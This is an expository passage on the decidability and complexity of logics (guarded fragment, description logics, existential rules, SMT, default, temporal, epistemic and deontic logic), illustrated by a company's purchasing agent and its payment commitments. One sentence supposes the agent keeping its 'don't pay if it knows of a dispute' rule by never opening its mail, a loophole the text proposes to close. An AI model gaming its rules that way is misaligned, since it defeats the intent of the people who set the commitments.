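The guarded fragment, GF, allows any number of variables, but a quantifier must come with a guard. This is a single atom that contains all the variables in play, so the allowed forms are ∀x̄ (guard → φ) and ∃x̄ (guard ∧ φ), where x̄ is a list of variables. (If φ has only one free variable, the guard is unnecessary.) Hajnal Andréka, Johan van Benthem and István Németi introduced the fragment as a generalisation of modal logic, which the next section covers. It can express "whenever an agent buys an item from a supplier, a current contract covers that item and supplier":

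- ∀a ∀s ∀i (buys(a, s, i) → ∃c (covers(c, s, i) ∧ current(c)))

A guarded sentence can compare objects only if they occur together in some atom. We can therefore unfold any model into a tree without changing which guarded sentences are true. The root holds a few objects that share an atom. Whenever the sentence requires another object for them, we attach a fresh copy of it, even if the original model used the same object elsewhere. Each node holds only a few objects, so there are finitely many kinds of node. To decide satisfiability, a program lists all the kinds and repeatedly deletes those whose requirements no remaining kind can meet, until no more can be deleted. The sentence has a model if a suitable starting kind remains.

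The number of kinds can be doubly exponential, and satisfiability for GF is 2EXPTIME-complete, where 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p of the input length n. If the number of arguments per predicate has a fixed limit, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Most company records have predicates with few arguments, so the EXPTIME result is usually the relevant one. GF also has the finite model property.

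But the guarded fragment can't express "every buyer has filed a statement about every supplier". If we put two copies of a company side by side, every guarded sentence without constants that was true of one copy is true of the pair. The rule fails for the pair, because the buyers in one copy have filed nothing about the suppliers in the other. FO² can express the rule because the rule needs only two variables. Kieroński and colleagues' triguarded fragment requires guards only when three or more variables are involved, so it can express both the statement rule and the contract rule. Its satisfiability problem is N2EXPTIME-complete (like NEXPTIME, but with doubly exponential certificates) and becomes undecidable if sentences may use equality freely.

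Some unguarded rules are easy to repair. Fiuk (2026), in *The Guarded Fragment with Nested Equivalences*, gives an access policy under which a user may open a document only if an administrator who manages it has granted that user permission. A purchasing rule of the same form is:

- ∀x ∀s (orders(x, s) → ∃m (authorises(m, x) ∧ oversees(m, s)))

No atom contains x, s and m together, so the rule lacks a guard, and it is also outside FO². But the verifier can add a new predicate, *link*(x, s, m), after ∃m as a guard. This doesn't affect satisfiability, because *link* could be true of everything. The same method fails for the conflict rule because its variables are universally quantified. If *link*(m, p, s) were added as a condition, the rule would hold trivially wherever *link* was false.

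### Description logics

Description logics don't use variables. They build concepts (one-place predicates) using roles (two-place predicates). Their main use is in ontologies, knowledge bases that define the terms of a field.

EL has only "and" (⊓), "some" (∃) and a concept ⊤ that covers everything. Its axioms state that one concept falls under another. The first of these is the approval rule:

- LargePayment ⊑ ∃signedBy.Manager
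- Manager ⊑ Trained
- ∃signedBy.Trained ⊑ Auditable

To check whether every large payment is auditable, a program uses one representative object for each concept. The first axiom links the representative large payment to the representative manager. The second marks that manager as trained, and the third marks the payment as auditable. With n concepts there are at most n² links for each role, and the program never removes one, so it finishes in polynomial time. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) extends this result to several more constructs. Like a set of definite clauses, an EL knowledge base is always consistent.

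EL can't express the company's supplier rule, "pay only approved suppliers", which needs the word "only":

- Payment ⊑ ∀paidTo.Approved

This makes a surprising difference. Baader and colleagues show that a logic with just "and" and "only" is already EXPTIME-complete when the knowledge base contains general axioms. "Only" passes a property along to whatever a role leads to, so a supplier's properties depend on which payments point to it. One representative supplier is no longer enough. The program may have to consider every set of concepts, and there are 2ⁿ of these. (The EL version of OWL 2, the web's standard ontology language, does allow a special case in which everything that anyone pays must be approved.)

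ALC adds "only", "or" and "not" to EL, and it is EXPTIME-complete. It is EXPTIME-hard because it contains the logic with "and" and "only", and it is in EXPTIME because its sentences translate into guarded sentences with two-place predicates. ALC can express the supplier rule but can't count signatures.

SROIQ, the logic on which the full version of OWL 2 is based, can express counts, such as a requirement for at least two managers' signatures. It can also refer to particular individuals, read roles backwards and chain them together. For example, a chain can state that whoever works for a department of a company works for the company. Kazakov (2009) notes in *An Extension of Regularity Conditions for Complex Role Inclusion Axioms* that unrestricted chains would easily make the logic undecidable, so SROIQ restricts how they may depend on each other. Kazakov's *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than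 SHOIQ* shows that SROIQ's standard reasoning problems are N2EXPTIME-complete. The upper bound comes from translating the knowledge base into an exponentially longer one in FO² with counting. Krötzsch (2011) explained on a W3C mailing list that the second exponential comes from the chains and tends to be small in practice, because complicated chains are rare. SROIQ still can't express the conflict rule, because it doesn't let a chain exclude another role.

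| Fragment | Why it is decidable | Cost of satisfiability | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays–Schönfinkel | named objects are enough | NEXPTIME-complete | nobody signs a payment to a supplier they own | every large payment has a manager's signature |
| FO² | models of at most exponential size | NEXPTIME-complete | every buyer has filed a statement about every supplier | nobody signs a payment to a supplier they own |
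| GF | tree-like models | 2EXPTIME-complete; EXPTIME-complete with few arguments per predicate | every purchase of an item from a supplier has a current contract | every buyer has filed a statement about every supplier |
| EL | one representative per concept | always satisfiable; consequence takes polynomial time | every large payment has a manager's signature | pay only approved suppliers |
| ALC | translates into GF | EXPTIME-complete | pay only approved suppliers | every large payment has two managers' signatures |
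| SROIQ | translates into FO² with counting | N2EXPTIME-complete | every large payment has two managers' signatures | nobody signs a payment to a supplier they own |

### The query must fit too

The complexities in the table are for satisfiability, except EL's. A test of consequence adds the negated query to the premises and checks satisfiability, so the negated query must also belong to the fragment. FO², GF and ALC are closed under negation, so this holds for any query in the same fragment.

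The Bernays–Schönfinkel class is not closed under negation. Suppose an auditor asks whether it follows that one manager signs all large payments, ∃m ∀p (large(p) → signs(m, p)). This query has the permitted form, but its negation, ∀m ∃p (large(p) ∧ ¬signs(m, p)), does not. Sorts don't help if the knowledge base contains the approval rule, because the negated query has an arrow from managers to payments and the approval rule has one from payments to managers, which together form a cycle. In general, no algorithm decides whether a query of the form ∃…∀… follows, even from an empty knowledge base. The counter-machine rules of the previous section, with a relation in place of the function symbol, can be written as a single sentence of the form ∀…∃…, and the negation of that sentence is such a query.

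According to *Querying the Guarded Fragment* (2013), a program can decide in 2EXPTIME whether a knowledge base written in GF entails a conjunctive query, even if the query's pattern is unguarded. The conflict rule forbids one such pattern, signs(m, p) ∧ paidTo(p, s) ∧ owns(m, s). A guarded knowledge base is therefore consistent with the conflict rule exactly when it doesn't entail this pattern. So the company can add any number of rules that forbid patterns to its guarded rules, and consistency is still decidable in 2EXPTIME. It couldn't do this with FO², for which Kieroński and colleagues list the same query problem as undecidable.

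### Approvals without end

Suppose the company adopts the rule that every approval is issued by someone who holds an approval:

- approval(a) → ∃y ∃b (issues(y, a) ∧ holds(y, b) ∧ approval(b))

This is an existential rule, a Datalog rule whose conclusion may assert that new individuals exist. A program can apply such rules as it would apply Datalog rules and invent a name whenever it needs one. Database researchers call this procedure the chase. Starting from one approval, it runs as follows:

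| Step | New atoms |
|---|---|
| start | approval(a₀) |
| 1 | issues(p₁, a₀), holds(p₁, a₁), approval(a₁) |
| 2 | issues(p₂, a₁), holds(p₂, a₂), approval(a₂) |
| 3 | issues(p₃, a₂), holds(p₃, a₃), approval(a₃) |

Although the chase never stops, its infinite result is a model of the rules and the facts, and it can be mapped into every other model in a way that preserves all its atoms. *Taming the Infinite Chase* (Calì, Gottlob and Kifer, 2012) explains that a conjunctive query follows from the rules and the facts exactly when its pattern occurs in this result.

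Suppose an auditor asks whether it follows that somebody issued an approval they hold. In each row of the table, the person issues one approval and holds the next. Each row is a renamed copy of the row before, so if nobody in the first few rows issues an approval they hold, nobody in a later row will. Nobody in the first few rows does, so the answer is no. A three-person company confirms this. Ana issues Ben's approval, Ben issues Cleo's and Cleo issues Ana's, so everyone follows the rule and nobody issues their own.

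The company presumably wanted every approval to trace back to someone with real authority, and neither the infinite chain nor the ring achieves that. The Datalog delegation rules did better because they started from the managers' authority and counted an atom as true only if the program could derive it.

The pattern in the table repeats because the approval-holder rule is guarded. An existential rule is guarded if one of its conditions contains all the variables that occur in its conditions, and this rule has a single condition with a single variable. For guarded rules the chase is tree-like, and Calì and colleagues prove that answering conjunctive queries is decidable. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in general, but for a fixed set of guarded rules it is only NP-complete, and polynomial if the query is a single atom. The general problem is easier for rules with only one condition, like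 this one. *The Impact of Disjunction on Reasoning under Existential Rules* (2014) gives PSPACE-completeness even when the rules are part of the input.

Consequence under arbitrary existential rules is undecidable, a result that *A New Finitely Controllable Class of Tuple Generating Dependencies* (2018) credits to Beeri and Vardi (1981). Calì and colleagues show that adding one unguarded rule to a set of guarded ones is enough to make consequence undecidable. Their guarded rules create an infinite sequence of numbers, and the unguarded rule pairs every number with every other to form a grid. Each row of the grid records a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and further guarded rules compute the next row.

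A company that needs unguarded rules can instead ensure that the chase stops. Most known tests for this forbid some kind of cycle among the rules. *Chase Termination Beyond Polynomial Time* (Hanisch and Krötzsch, 2024) gives conditions that allow certain cycles and still guarantee termination, though the chase may then take far longer than polynomial time in the size of the data.

### Small additions that break decidability

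First-order logic becomes undecidable when formulas may use three variables instead of two. Bednarczyk and colleagues instead restrict the order in which variables may appear. In their adjacent fragment, neighbouring arguments of a predicate must be the same variable or variables next to each other in the order of quantification. So p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₂) is allowed, but p(x₁, x₃) isn't. Satisfiability in this fragment is decidable with any number of variables, although the running time can grow by one exponential for each extra variable. They show that relaxing the ordering condition makes satisfiability undecidable even with only three variables.

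Transitivity causes similar problems for GF. "A superior's superior is also a superior" needs three variables, and no single atom contains all three to serve as a guard. If the logic instead allows relations to be declared transitive, GF with two such relations is undecidable even when sentences use only two variables, according to *Finite Satisfiability of the Two-Variable Guarded Fragment with Transitive Guards* (2016). A transitive relation connects objects that are far apart in the tree, so unfolding a model no longer preserves transitivity. Satisfiability becomes decidable again if the transitive relations occur only in guards. But *Query Answering with Transitive and Linear-Ordered Data* (2022) reports that answering conjunctive queries remains undecidable even then, so the method of adding forbidden patterns is no longer available.

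Decidability can depend on whether relations are nested or independent. "In the same department" and "in the same company" are nested, because two people in the same department are always in the same company. Fiuk proves that GF without equality stays decidable with any number of nested relations of this kind, although each one can add an exponential to the complexity. "In the same department" and "in the same age group" are independent, and two independent relations make the problem undecidable with three variables.

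### Numbers and SMT solvers

None of these fragments has built-in arithmetic, but the approval rule depends on an amount. SMT solvers combine a SAT solver with procedures for particular theories, such as linear arithmetic. Suppose payments over €10,000 need a signature, this invoice has none, its net price is at least €9,000, and tax adds 20%. To test whether ¬pay follows, the SMT solver adds *pay*. It treats each comparison as an atom, and the SAT solver derives "the total is at most €10,000". The arithmetic procedure then finds that this contradicts the net price and tax, which make the total at least €10,800. The SMT solver adds a clause excluding this combination. No satisfying assignment remains, so ¬pay follows.

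Without quantifiers, many useful theories are decidable:

- equality with arbitrary functions and predicates
- linear arithmetic over the real numbers or the whole numbers
- arrays
- machine integers with a fixed number of bits

Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen showed in 1979 how to combine such decision procedures, under mild conditions, when the theories share only the equals sign. A rule about one particular invoice can therefore use the predicate *flagged* and stay decidable, even though that predicate made Presburger's theory undecidable in the previous section. The designers of Cedar, a language for access policies, kept its rules within decidable theories of this kind.

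Rules that multiply two unknown whole numbers, such as a quantity and a price, remain undecidable even without quantifiers, because they can express the polynomial equations of Matiyasevich's theorem. A solver may therefore answer "unknown" or run forever. Limiting orders to 1,000 units restores decidability, because there are only finitely many quantities to check and the product is linear once the quantity is fixed. Using machine integers also restores decidability, but they wrap around when a result is too large, so a proof applies to the company's actual payments only if its software wraps around in the same way.

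Quantified rules with arithmetic are undecidable in general, but thresholds are an exception. *Bernays-Schoenfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* (2015) adds comparisons between real-valued variables and fixed numbers, as in "every payment over €10,000", to Bernays–Schönfinkel without raising its complexity class. Adding rules that limit the difference between two amounts makes the problem undecidable.

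### Rewriting a problem to fit

In 2017 Padon and colleagues showed that a verification problem that looks undecidable can sometimes be rewritten to fit a decidable fragment. Their example was Paxos, a family of protocols by which unreliable computers agree on a single value. The property to prove is that no two computers ever decide on different values. The standard method uses an inductive invariant, a sentence that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and implies the desired property. For each of these three claims, the verifier tests whether its negation is satisfiable. The invariant appears in these tests both as an assumption and negated, so its quantifiers must fit the fragment in both forms.

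Paxos numbers its rounds and relies on majorities, neither of which Bernays–Schönfinkel can express directly. Padon and colleagues replaced the numbers with a set whose order is described by four axioms. They gave majorities their own sort, and mainly needed the fact that any two majorities share a member. Every axiom is true of the actual round numbers and majorities, so any proof from the axioms also applies to the original design.

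The rewritten problem still had cycles among its sorts, which the researchers broke by replacing existential formulas with new relations. In the purchasing example, one rule might require a manager for every payment, and another might mention managers who have some payment to review. The verifier can replace "m has some payment to review" with busy(m), and update *busy* whenever someone assigns a payment. This removes the arrow from managers to payments. A person has to think of the new relation, but in Padon and colleagues' method a program checks that the replacement is sound.

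They used this method to verify Paxos and five variants, three of which had no earlier machine-checked safety proof. When a check failed, the solver could always produce a finite counterexample. They proved only the designs correct, not the programs that implement them, and had to supply the invariants themselves. In 2018 Taube and colleagues extended the approach to implementations of two such protocols, and in 2022 Yao and colleagues presented DuoAI, which found invariants for several versions of Paxos automatically.

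### Should a company restrict its language?

*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) compares two small languages for describing concepts. Both have "and", "all" and "some". The larger one can also restrict a role, for example from "supplier" to "insured supplier". Subsumption is the task of deciding whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the smaller language, a program can do this in quadratic time by comparing the descriptions piece by piece. With restricted roles, the problem is coNP-complete.

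Suppose all of a company's suppliers are insured, and all its insured suppliers are certified. Then all its suppliers are certified, but no single piece of the description states this, so the program has to combine two pieces. Brachman and Levesque show that enough of these combinations can encode any question of consequence in propositional logic. They called the sudden jump in the computation required a "computational cliff" and warned against trusting intuition about where it occurs. Two additions that seem more likely to cause the jump, "at least n" and chains of roles, turned out not to.

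The later results on EL confirm the warning and also limit where the quadratic algorithm applies. The smaller language contains "and" and "all", and Baader and colleagues showed that reasoning with these is EXPTIME-hard once there are general axioms. A company's policies are mostly axioms of this kind, so the algorithm would not be enough for them.

Levesque and Brachman concluded that general-purpose systems should leave out any construct that makes correct classification too slow in the worst case. They rejected relying on faster computers or good average times, because neither provides a guarantee in a life-or-death application. They also rejected letting a system miss some consequences of a definition, because the definition may then mean something different in the system than its writer intended.

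In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), Doyle and Patil drew on their experience with NIKL, a system of this type, to object that languages restricted in this way are no longer general-purpose. If the language can't express a definition, users have to enter the concept as an undefined term, about which the system can infer very little. Or they write the missing part in some other program, which brings back the slow computations without any common standard. Doyle and Patil also argued that a construct that can require slow computations need not slow a system down much if it is used sparingly, and Krötzsch's remark about chains in SROIQ supports this. They would rather have a fully expressive language and accept that the system sometimes misses a consequence. They thought the value of an answer should be weighed against the computation it requires.

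Their first objection is the most serious for the purchasing agent. In EL, the company would have to enter the conflict rule as a bare concept, *Conflicted*, and someone would have to decide by hand which payments belong to it. The verifier would answer every question quickly and completely, but it could never detect that Ana owns the supplier she is paying. Missed consequences only delay payments if the agent waits for a proof of *permitted*. They matter more when a trading partner runs its own verifier, because two verifiers can give different answers about the same commitments unless both are sound and complete. Levesque and Brachman's advice is therefore strongest for commitments that other parties have to check.

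## What do exceptions, time and knowledge add to the cost?

Suppose the company adds three commitments: the agent pays listed suppliers unless there is a dispute, it eventually pays for every order, and it never pays an invoice it knows is disputed. "Unless", "eventually" and "knows" go beyond the connectives and quantifiers used so far, and they increase the computation needed to check consequences by very different amounts.

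### Exceptions

If the company writes the exception as (listed ∧ ¬disputed) → pay, the verifier needs the sentence ¬disputed to conclude pay, and nobody records each dispute that hasn't happened. The company wants the agent to pay when nothing points to a dispute, and to stop if evidence of one turns up. Logical consequence can't work this way, because adding a fact never removes a consequence.

In default logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion. A default α : β / γ lets a program derive γ once it has derived α, provided that β, the justification, is consistent with everything it accepts. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The company's rule becomes:

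- listed : ¬disputed / pay

"Everything it accepts" is circular, because what the program accepts depends on which defaults it applies. Reiter's solution is to test a proposed answer, a set of sentences E. He uses E to decide which defaults have consistent justifications, then derives everything that follows from the knowledge base by ordinary logic and those defaults. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

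If *listed* is the only fact, the consequences of *listed* and *pay* form an extension. They don't include *disputed*, so the default applies and produces *pay*. The consequences of *listed* alone are not an extension, because the default would add *pay* to them. Adding the fact *disputed* blocks the default. The only extension is then the set of consequences of *listed* and *disputed*, which doesn't include *pay*.

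A set of defaults can have several extensions. Suppose one rule escalates an invoice unless it is settled, and another settles it unless it is escalated. Datalog could not layer these rules, but as defaults they have two extensions, one for each outcome. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) states that n defaults can have any number of extensions from 0 to 2ⁿ. The default "Reopen a case unless someone has reopened it" has none, because if a candidate extension lacks *reopened*, the default adds it, and if it contains *reopened*, nothing supports it. Normal defaults, whose justification is the same as their conclusion, always have an extension. The dispute rule isn't normal, and *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* explains that interactions between defaults can force a designer to use rules that lack this guarantee.

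A verifier can check whether *pay* is in some extension (credulous reasoning) or in all of them (sceptical reasoning). Sceptical reasoning is safer for payments, but only if at least one extension exists. If none exists, every sentence is trivially in all of them, just as every sentence follows from inconsistent commitments.

Thomas and Vollmer report that Gottlob and Stillman independently determined the complexity of propositional default logic in 1992. Deciding whether an extension exists, or whether some extension contains a given sentence, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Sceptical reasoning is Π₂ᵖ-complete. These two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE. A Σ₂ᵖ question is whether there is an x such that something easy to check holds for all y. In a Π₂ᵖ question, such as the improved consistency check from the first section, the quantifiers are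 in the opposite order. For default logic, a program searches for a set of defaults to apply, and for each candidate it must check what holds in all interpretations. So even with an instant SAT solver, the program might have to search exponentially many sets of defaults.

Simpler sentences don't always remove this search. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) classifies the complexity for every choice of connectives, which ranges from trivial to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even when all the formulas are literals, deciding whether an extension exists is NP-complete. If one default assumes x and another assumes ¬x, each extension gives x a truth value, so the extensions from n such pairs cover every row of a truth table with n variables. A company can avoid many of these choices by ranking its defaults. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*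 (2011) shows that in two logics where priorities control the order in which defaults are applied, a complete ranking lowers the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Many cases, such as those with only Horn clauses, then take polynomial time.

First-order default reasoning isn't even semi-decidable, a result that Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, credit to Reiter. We can see why by adding a default with no premise, : ¬halted / clear, to the definite clauses that describe a two-counter machine. The default applies exactly when *halted* doesn't follow from the clauses, so *clear* is in the only extension exactly when the machine runs forever. A program that could confirm every default conclusion could therefore confirm every case in which a machine never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

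### A cheaper logic of exceptions

Defeasible logic treats exceptions as a contest between rules. The company writes:

- r₁: listed ⇒ pay
- r₂: disputed ⇒ ¬pay
- r₂ > r₁ (the dispute rule has priority)

To derive *pay* from r₁, a program must derive *listed* and deal with every rule for ¬pay. It can do this by proving that one of the opposing rule's conditions is underivable, or by finding an applicable rule for *pay* with priority over it. If no fact or rule supplies *disputed*, the program proves it underivable, r₂ fails, and *pay* follows. If *disputed* is a fact, r₂ wins and ¬pay follows. Without the priority, the two rules would block each other and neither conclusion would follow. (The logic also has strict rules for conclusions without exceptions, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but never support one.)

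Maher shows in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in linear time. His algorithm works like the one for definite clauses, but it also tracks failures. When the program proves a condition underivable, it deletes every rule that has that condition, and a literal with no rules left is underivable too. Maher first translates away the priorities and defeaters, which makes the rules longer by at most a constant factor. By contrast, sceptical default reasoning is coNP-hard even when the facts are literals and the defaults are Horn rules.

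This speed comes with two limits. As with definite clauses, the company can't state an "either … or" fact. The program must also prove that a condition fails, which it can't do when rules form a loop. Suppose invoice 7 counts as disputed if invoice 8 does, and vice versa. With no dispute on record, default logic would allow payment, but the defeasible program can never prove *disputed* underivable, so it never derives *pay*. This fits a policy of waiting for a proof before paying.

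Maher reports that first-order defeasible logic is semi-decidable, while first-order default logic is not. The difference arises because defeasible logic requires a finite derivation for each conclusion, including the conclusion that something is underivable. A semi-decidable logic can still require a lot of computation. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) finds that inference in a variant of defeasible logic is linear for propositional rules but exponential for arbitrary ones.

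### Time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes an endless sequence of moments. It adds four operators to propositional logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next moment |
| F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment until then |

For a single order, the new commitment is G (ordered → F paid). It sets no deadline, so an agent that hasn't paid after ten years hasn't yet broken it. To set a deadline two moments after the order, the company can replace F paid with paid ∨ X paid ∨ X X paid.

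A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in the 1980s that satisfiability in LTL is PSPACE-complete, and so is consequence. A satisfiable formula always has a model that runs for a while and then repeats a cycle forever. The cycle can be exponentially long, but a program can guess it one moment at a time, storing only the current moment, the start of the cycle and the "eventually" formulas it still has to make true. The proof of hardness resembles Cook's, but Cook needed separate atoms for every step of the machine's run. With G, one formula covers all the steps, so a short formula can describe an exponentially long run. Sistla and Clarke also showed that satisfiability is only NP-complete for formulas with F and G but without X and U. The commitment to pay eventually is in this fragment, but the version with a deadline isn't.

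To cover all orders at once, the company needs a quantifier: ∀i G (ordered(i) → F paid(i)). If quantifiers and temporal operators can mix freely, no program can list all the valid formulas, meaning those true in every interpretation. First-order temporal logic therefore has no sound and complete proof procedure, although ordinary first-order logic does.

The two-counter machines show this too. Let each moment be one step of the machine, and a counter's value be the number of objects with property A. A formula can require that no object has A at the start, that exactly one object gains it when the machine adds 1, and that exactly one loses it when the machine subtracts 1. The second counter uses another property. The formula "if all this holds, the machine never halts" is valid exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that listed the valid formulas would again solve the halting problem.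 The argument depends on every moment in temporal logic being finitely many steps from the start. It fails for ordinary first-order logic because models there can also contain moments infinitely far from the start, like the extra numbers in some models of Peano arithmetic, and the machine can halt at one of those.

The monodic restriction, which allows at most one free variable in a formula that begins with a temporal operator, recovers part of what was lost. F paid(i) is allowed, but G liable(m, s), "manager m stays liable to supplier s", isn't. The language must also exclude equality, because the formulas about counters are already monodic and use equality to express "exactly one". Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev showed in 2002 that a program can list all the valid monodic formulas that contain no equality or function symbols.

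Consequence remains undecidable, since these formulas include most of ordinary first-order logic. In 2000, however, Wolter and Zakharyaschev showed with Ian Hodkinson that it becomes decidable if the first-order part stays within a fragment such as FO² or the guarded fragment. Deciding it can still require exponential memory, even for formulas with a single variable, such as the commitment to pay every order. A company can often stay within the restriction by tracking one object at a time, for example by recording the supplier in the order and then following only the order.

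These costs are for deciding what follows from temporal commitments. Checking whether a given design satisfies them is model checking, a separate problem.

### Knowledge

Logicians interpret "knows" using possible worlds. An agent knows φ, written K φ, if φ is true in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. Suppose the agent hasn't read today's mail, which may contain a notice of dispute. It can't tell a world with a dispute from one without, so neither K disputed nor K ¬disputed is true. The commitment K disputed → ¬pay then allows the agent to pay, but the stricter commitment pay → K ¬disputed forbids it.

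The standard logic for knowledge, S5, assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give these costs:

| Language | Satisfiability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| several agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
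| several agents and common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Reasoning about one agent's knowledge is no harder than propositional logic, because nested claims reduce to unnested ones. For example, "the agent knows that it knows φ" is equivalent to "the agent knows φ". With two agents, "the buyer knows that the supplier doesn't know that the buyer knows φ" has no shorter equivalent. A program must then follow branches of possible worlds as deep as the nesting, but it needs only polynomial memory because it can follow them one at a time.

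Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the supplier emails a notice of dispute and the agent reads it. The supplier doesn't know that the agent has read it until the agent replies, and the agent doesn't know that the supplier has read the reply. Each email adds only one level, so no number of them produces common knowledge, though van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that a phone call does. If a contract suspends payment only once a dispute is common knowledge, emails might therefore never trigger the suspension. Reasoning about common knowledge also takes more computation, because a program has to consider chains of worlds that can be exponentially long.

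Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi showed in 1989 that combining knowledge with time can make reasoning undecidable. This happens with several agents that never forget, if the language has both temporal operators and common knowledge.

An agent can keep the commitment K disputed → ¬pay simply by never opening its mail. The company could close this loophole using the language in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024), where questions have costs, agents have budgets, and agents can pool their budgets to buy an answer. A rule could then forbid payment whenever the agent had the budget to ask whether there was a dispute and the answer would have been yes. Satisfiability in this logic is decidable, but Dolgorukov and colleagues assume that agents reason perfectly once they have the information.

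### Logical omniscience

Under the standard definition of knowledge, an agent knows every statement φ that follows from what it knows, because φ is true in every world where all of that is true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar therefore knows which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. They add that cryptography works only because real intruders aren't omniscient and can't factor large numbers in a reasonable time.

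The standard definition of knowledge affects whether an auditor finds that the agent broke its commitment. Suppose *disputed* follows from the delivery records and a long contract, but the shortest refutation that proves it is as long as those of the pigeonhole formulas. The definition counts the agent as knowing about the dispute, and so as having broken its commitment, although it could not have worked this out in time. With first-order contracts, the definition would count the agent as knowing the answers to questions that no algorithm can decide.

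Hector Levesque replied in 1984 by separating explicit from implicit belief. He replaced worlds with situations, in which an atom can be true, false, neither or both. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation it considers possible supports that sentence. Its implicit beliefs are those that follow from its explicit beliefs by ordinary logic.

Suppose that in some situation *pay* and *listed* are true, *signed* is false, and *large* is both true and false. This situation supports all four sentences of the original purchasing knowledge base, including the approval rule, ¬pay ∨ ¬large ∨ signed, which it supports because it supports ¬large. But it does not support ¬pay, so an agent can explicitly believe all four sentences without explicitly believing that it will not pay. When beliefs and queries are in clause form, the test for explicit belief is whether the queried clause contains,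 or is, one of the clauses the agent started with. A program can check this in time proportional to the length of the beliefs multiplied by the length of the query.

Levesque's definition avoids omniscience, but it attributes too little knowledge to the agent for the company's purposes. An agent that had read "invoices with a complaint are disputed" and "invoice 7 has a complaint" could deny explicitly believing that invoice 7 is disputed. It would be more practical to define what an agent knows as whatever a named procedure, such as the bottom-up procedure for Datalog, derives from the records the agent had. An auditor can then run the same procedure on the same records and get the same answer.

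### Obligations after a breach

Suppose the company wants the agent to report any large payment it makes without a signature:

- (pay ∧ large ∧ ¬signed) → report

This conditional adds nothing to the knowledge base. The approval rule already makes its condition impossible, so the conditional follows from that rule, and so does the same conditional with ¬report in place of report. If the agent makes such a payment and someone records it, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent and every sentence follows from it. A plain conditional is therefore not useful for specifying what to do after a breach.

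Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, adds an operator for "ought". O φ is true if φ is true in every ideal world. O works like K, except that the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. But this isn't enough either, as an example that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 shows. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A natural translation is:

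- O go
- O (go → tell)
- ¬go → O ¬tell
- ¬go

The first two sentences entail O tell, and the last two entail O ¬tell, so no world can be ideal. Writing the third sentence as O (¬go → ¬tell) removes the contradiction, but this formula already follows from O go, because he goes in every ideal world. O (¬go → tell) follows for the same reason.

Bengt Hansson's 1969 solution ranks worlds from better to worse. O(ψ | φ) means that ψ is true in the best of the worlds where φ is true. The company might rank worlds where every large payment has a signature highest, worlds where the agent reports its unsigned payments next, and all others last. Given an unsigned payment, the agent ought to report it, and it still ought not to have made the payment.

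A default would give the wrong result here. A dispute cancels the duty to pay, so an agent that withholds payment during a dispute has done nothing wrong. But an unsigned payment breaks the approval rule without cancelling it, and an auditor needs to see that violation.

When commitments involve several parties, a logic must also distinguish being committed not to do something from having no commitment at all. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, give the example of a party invitation. A guest who declines is committed to staying away, while one who never replies has no commitment either way. A supplier who rejects the company's terms differs in the same way from one who hasn't answered. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana also note that STIT, an established logic of what agents "see to", is undecidable for groups.

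For the reporting duty, the company can avoid deontic logic altogether by giving breaches their own predicate, with stratified negation as before:

- (paid(i) ∧ large(i) ∧ not approved(i)) → breach(i)
- breach(i) → mustReport(i)

These rules stay consistent whatever the agent does, and if they are fixed, a program can evaluate them in polynomial time. But they no longer state that the agent follows the approval rule, so a verifier can't use them to derive that the agent won't pay.

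## Can one check that an agent keeps its commitments?

When the verifier derived that the purchasing agent won't pay an unsigned invoice, it assumed that the agent follows the approval rule. To check whether the agent does, the verifier also needs a description of what the agent and its surroundings can do. The agent keeps its commitments if they are true of every run the described system can produce. There may be far fewer such runs than models of the knowledge base.

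Conformance can be easier to decide than consequence. No algorithm decides first-order consequence, but a short program can check a first-order rule against one finite database. Model checking similarly tests whether a described system's behaviour over time satisfies a temporal formula. The name fits the logical sense of "model", since a system that satisfies a formula is a model of it.

### A purchasing agent with four states

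Suppose the agent handles one large invoice at a time, and its designer describes it with four states:

| State | True atoms | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | 1 (no reply yet), 2 (a manager signs) |
| 2 | large, signed | 3 (the agent pays), 4 (the manager withdraws the signature just as the agent pays) |
| 3 | large, signed, pay | 1 (the next invoice arrives) |
| 4 | large, pay | 1 (the next invoice arrives) |

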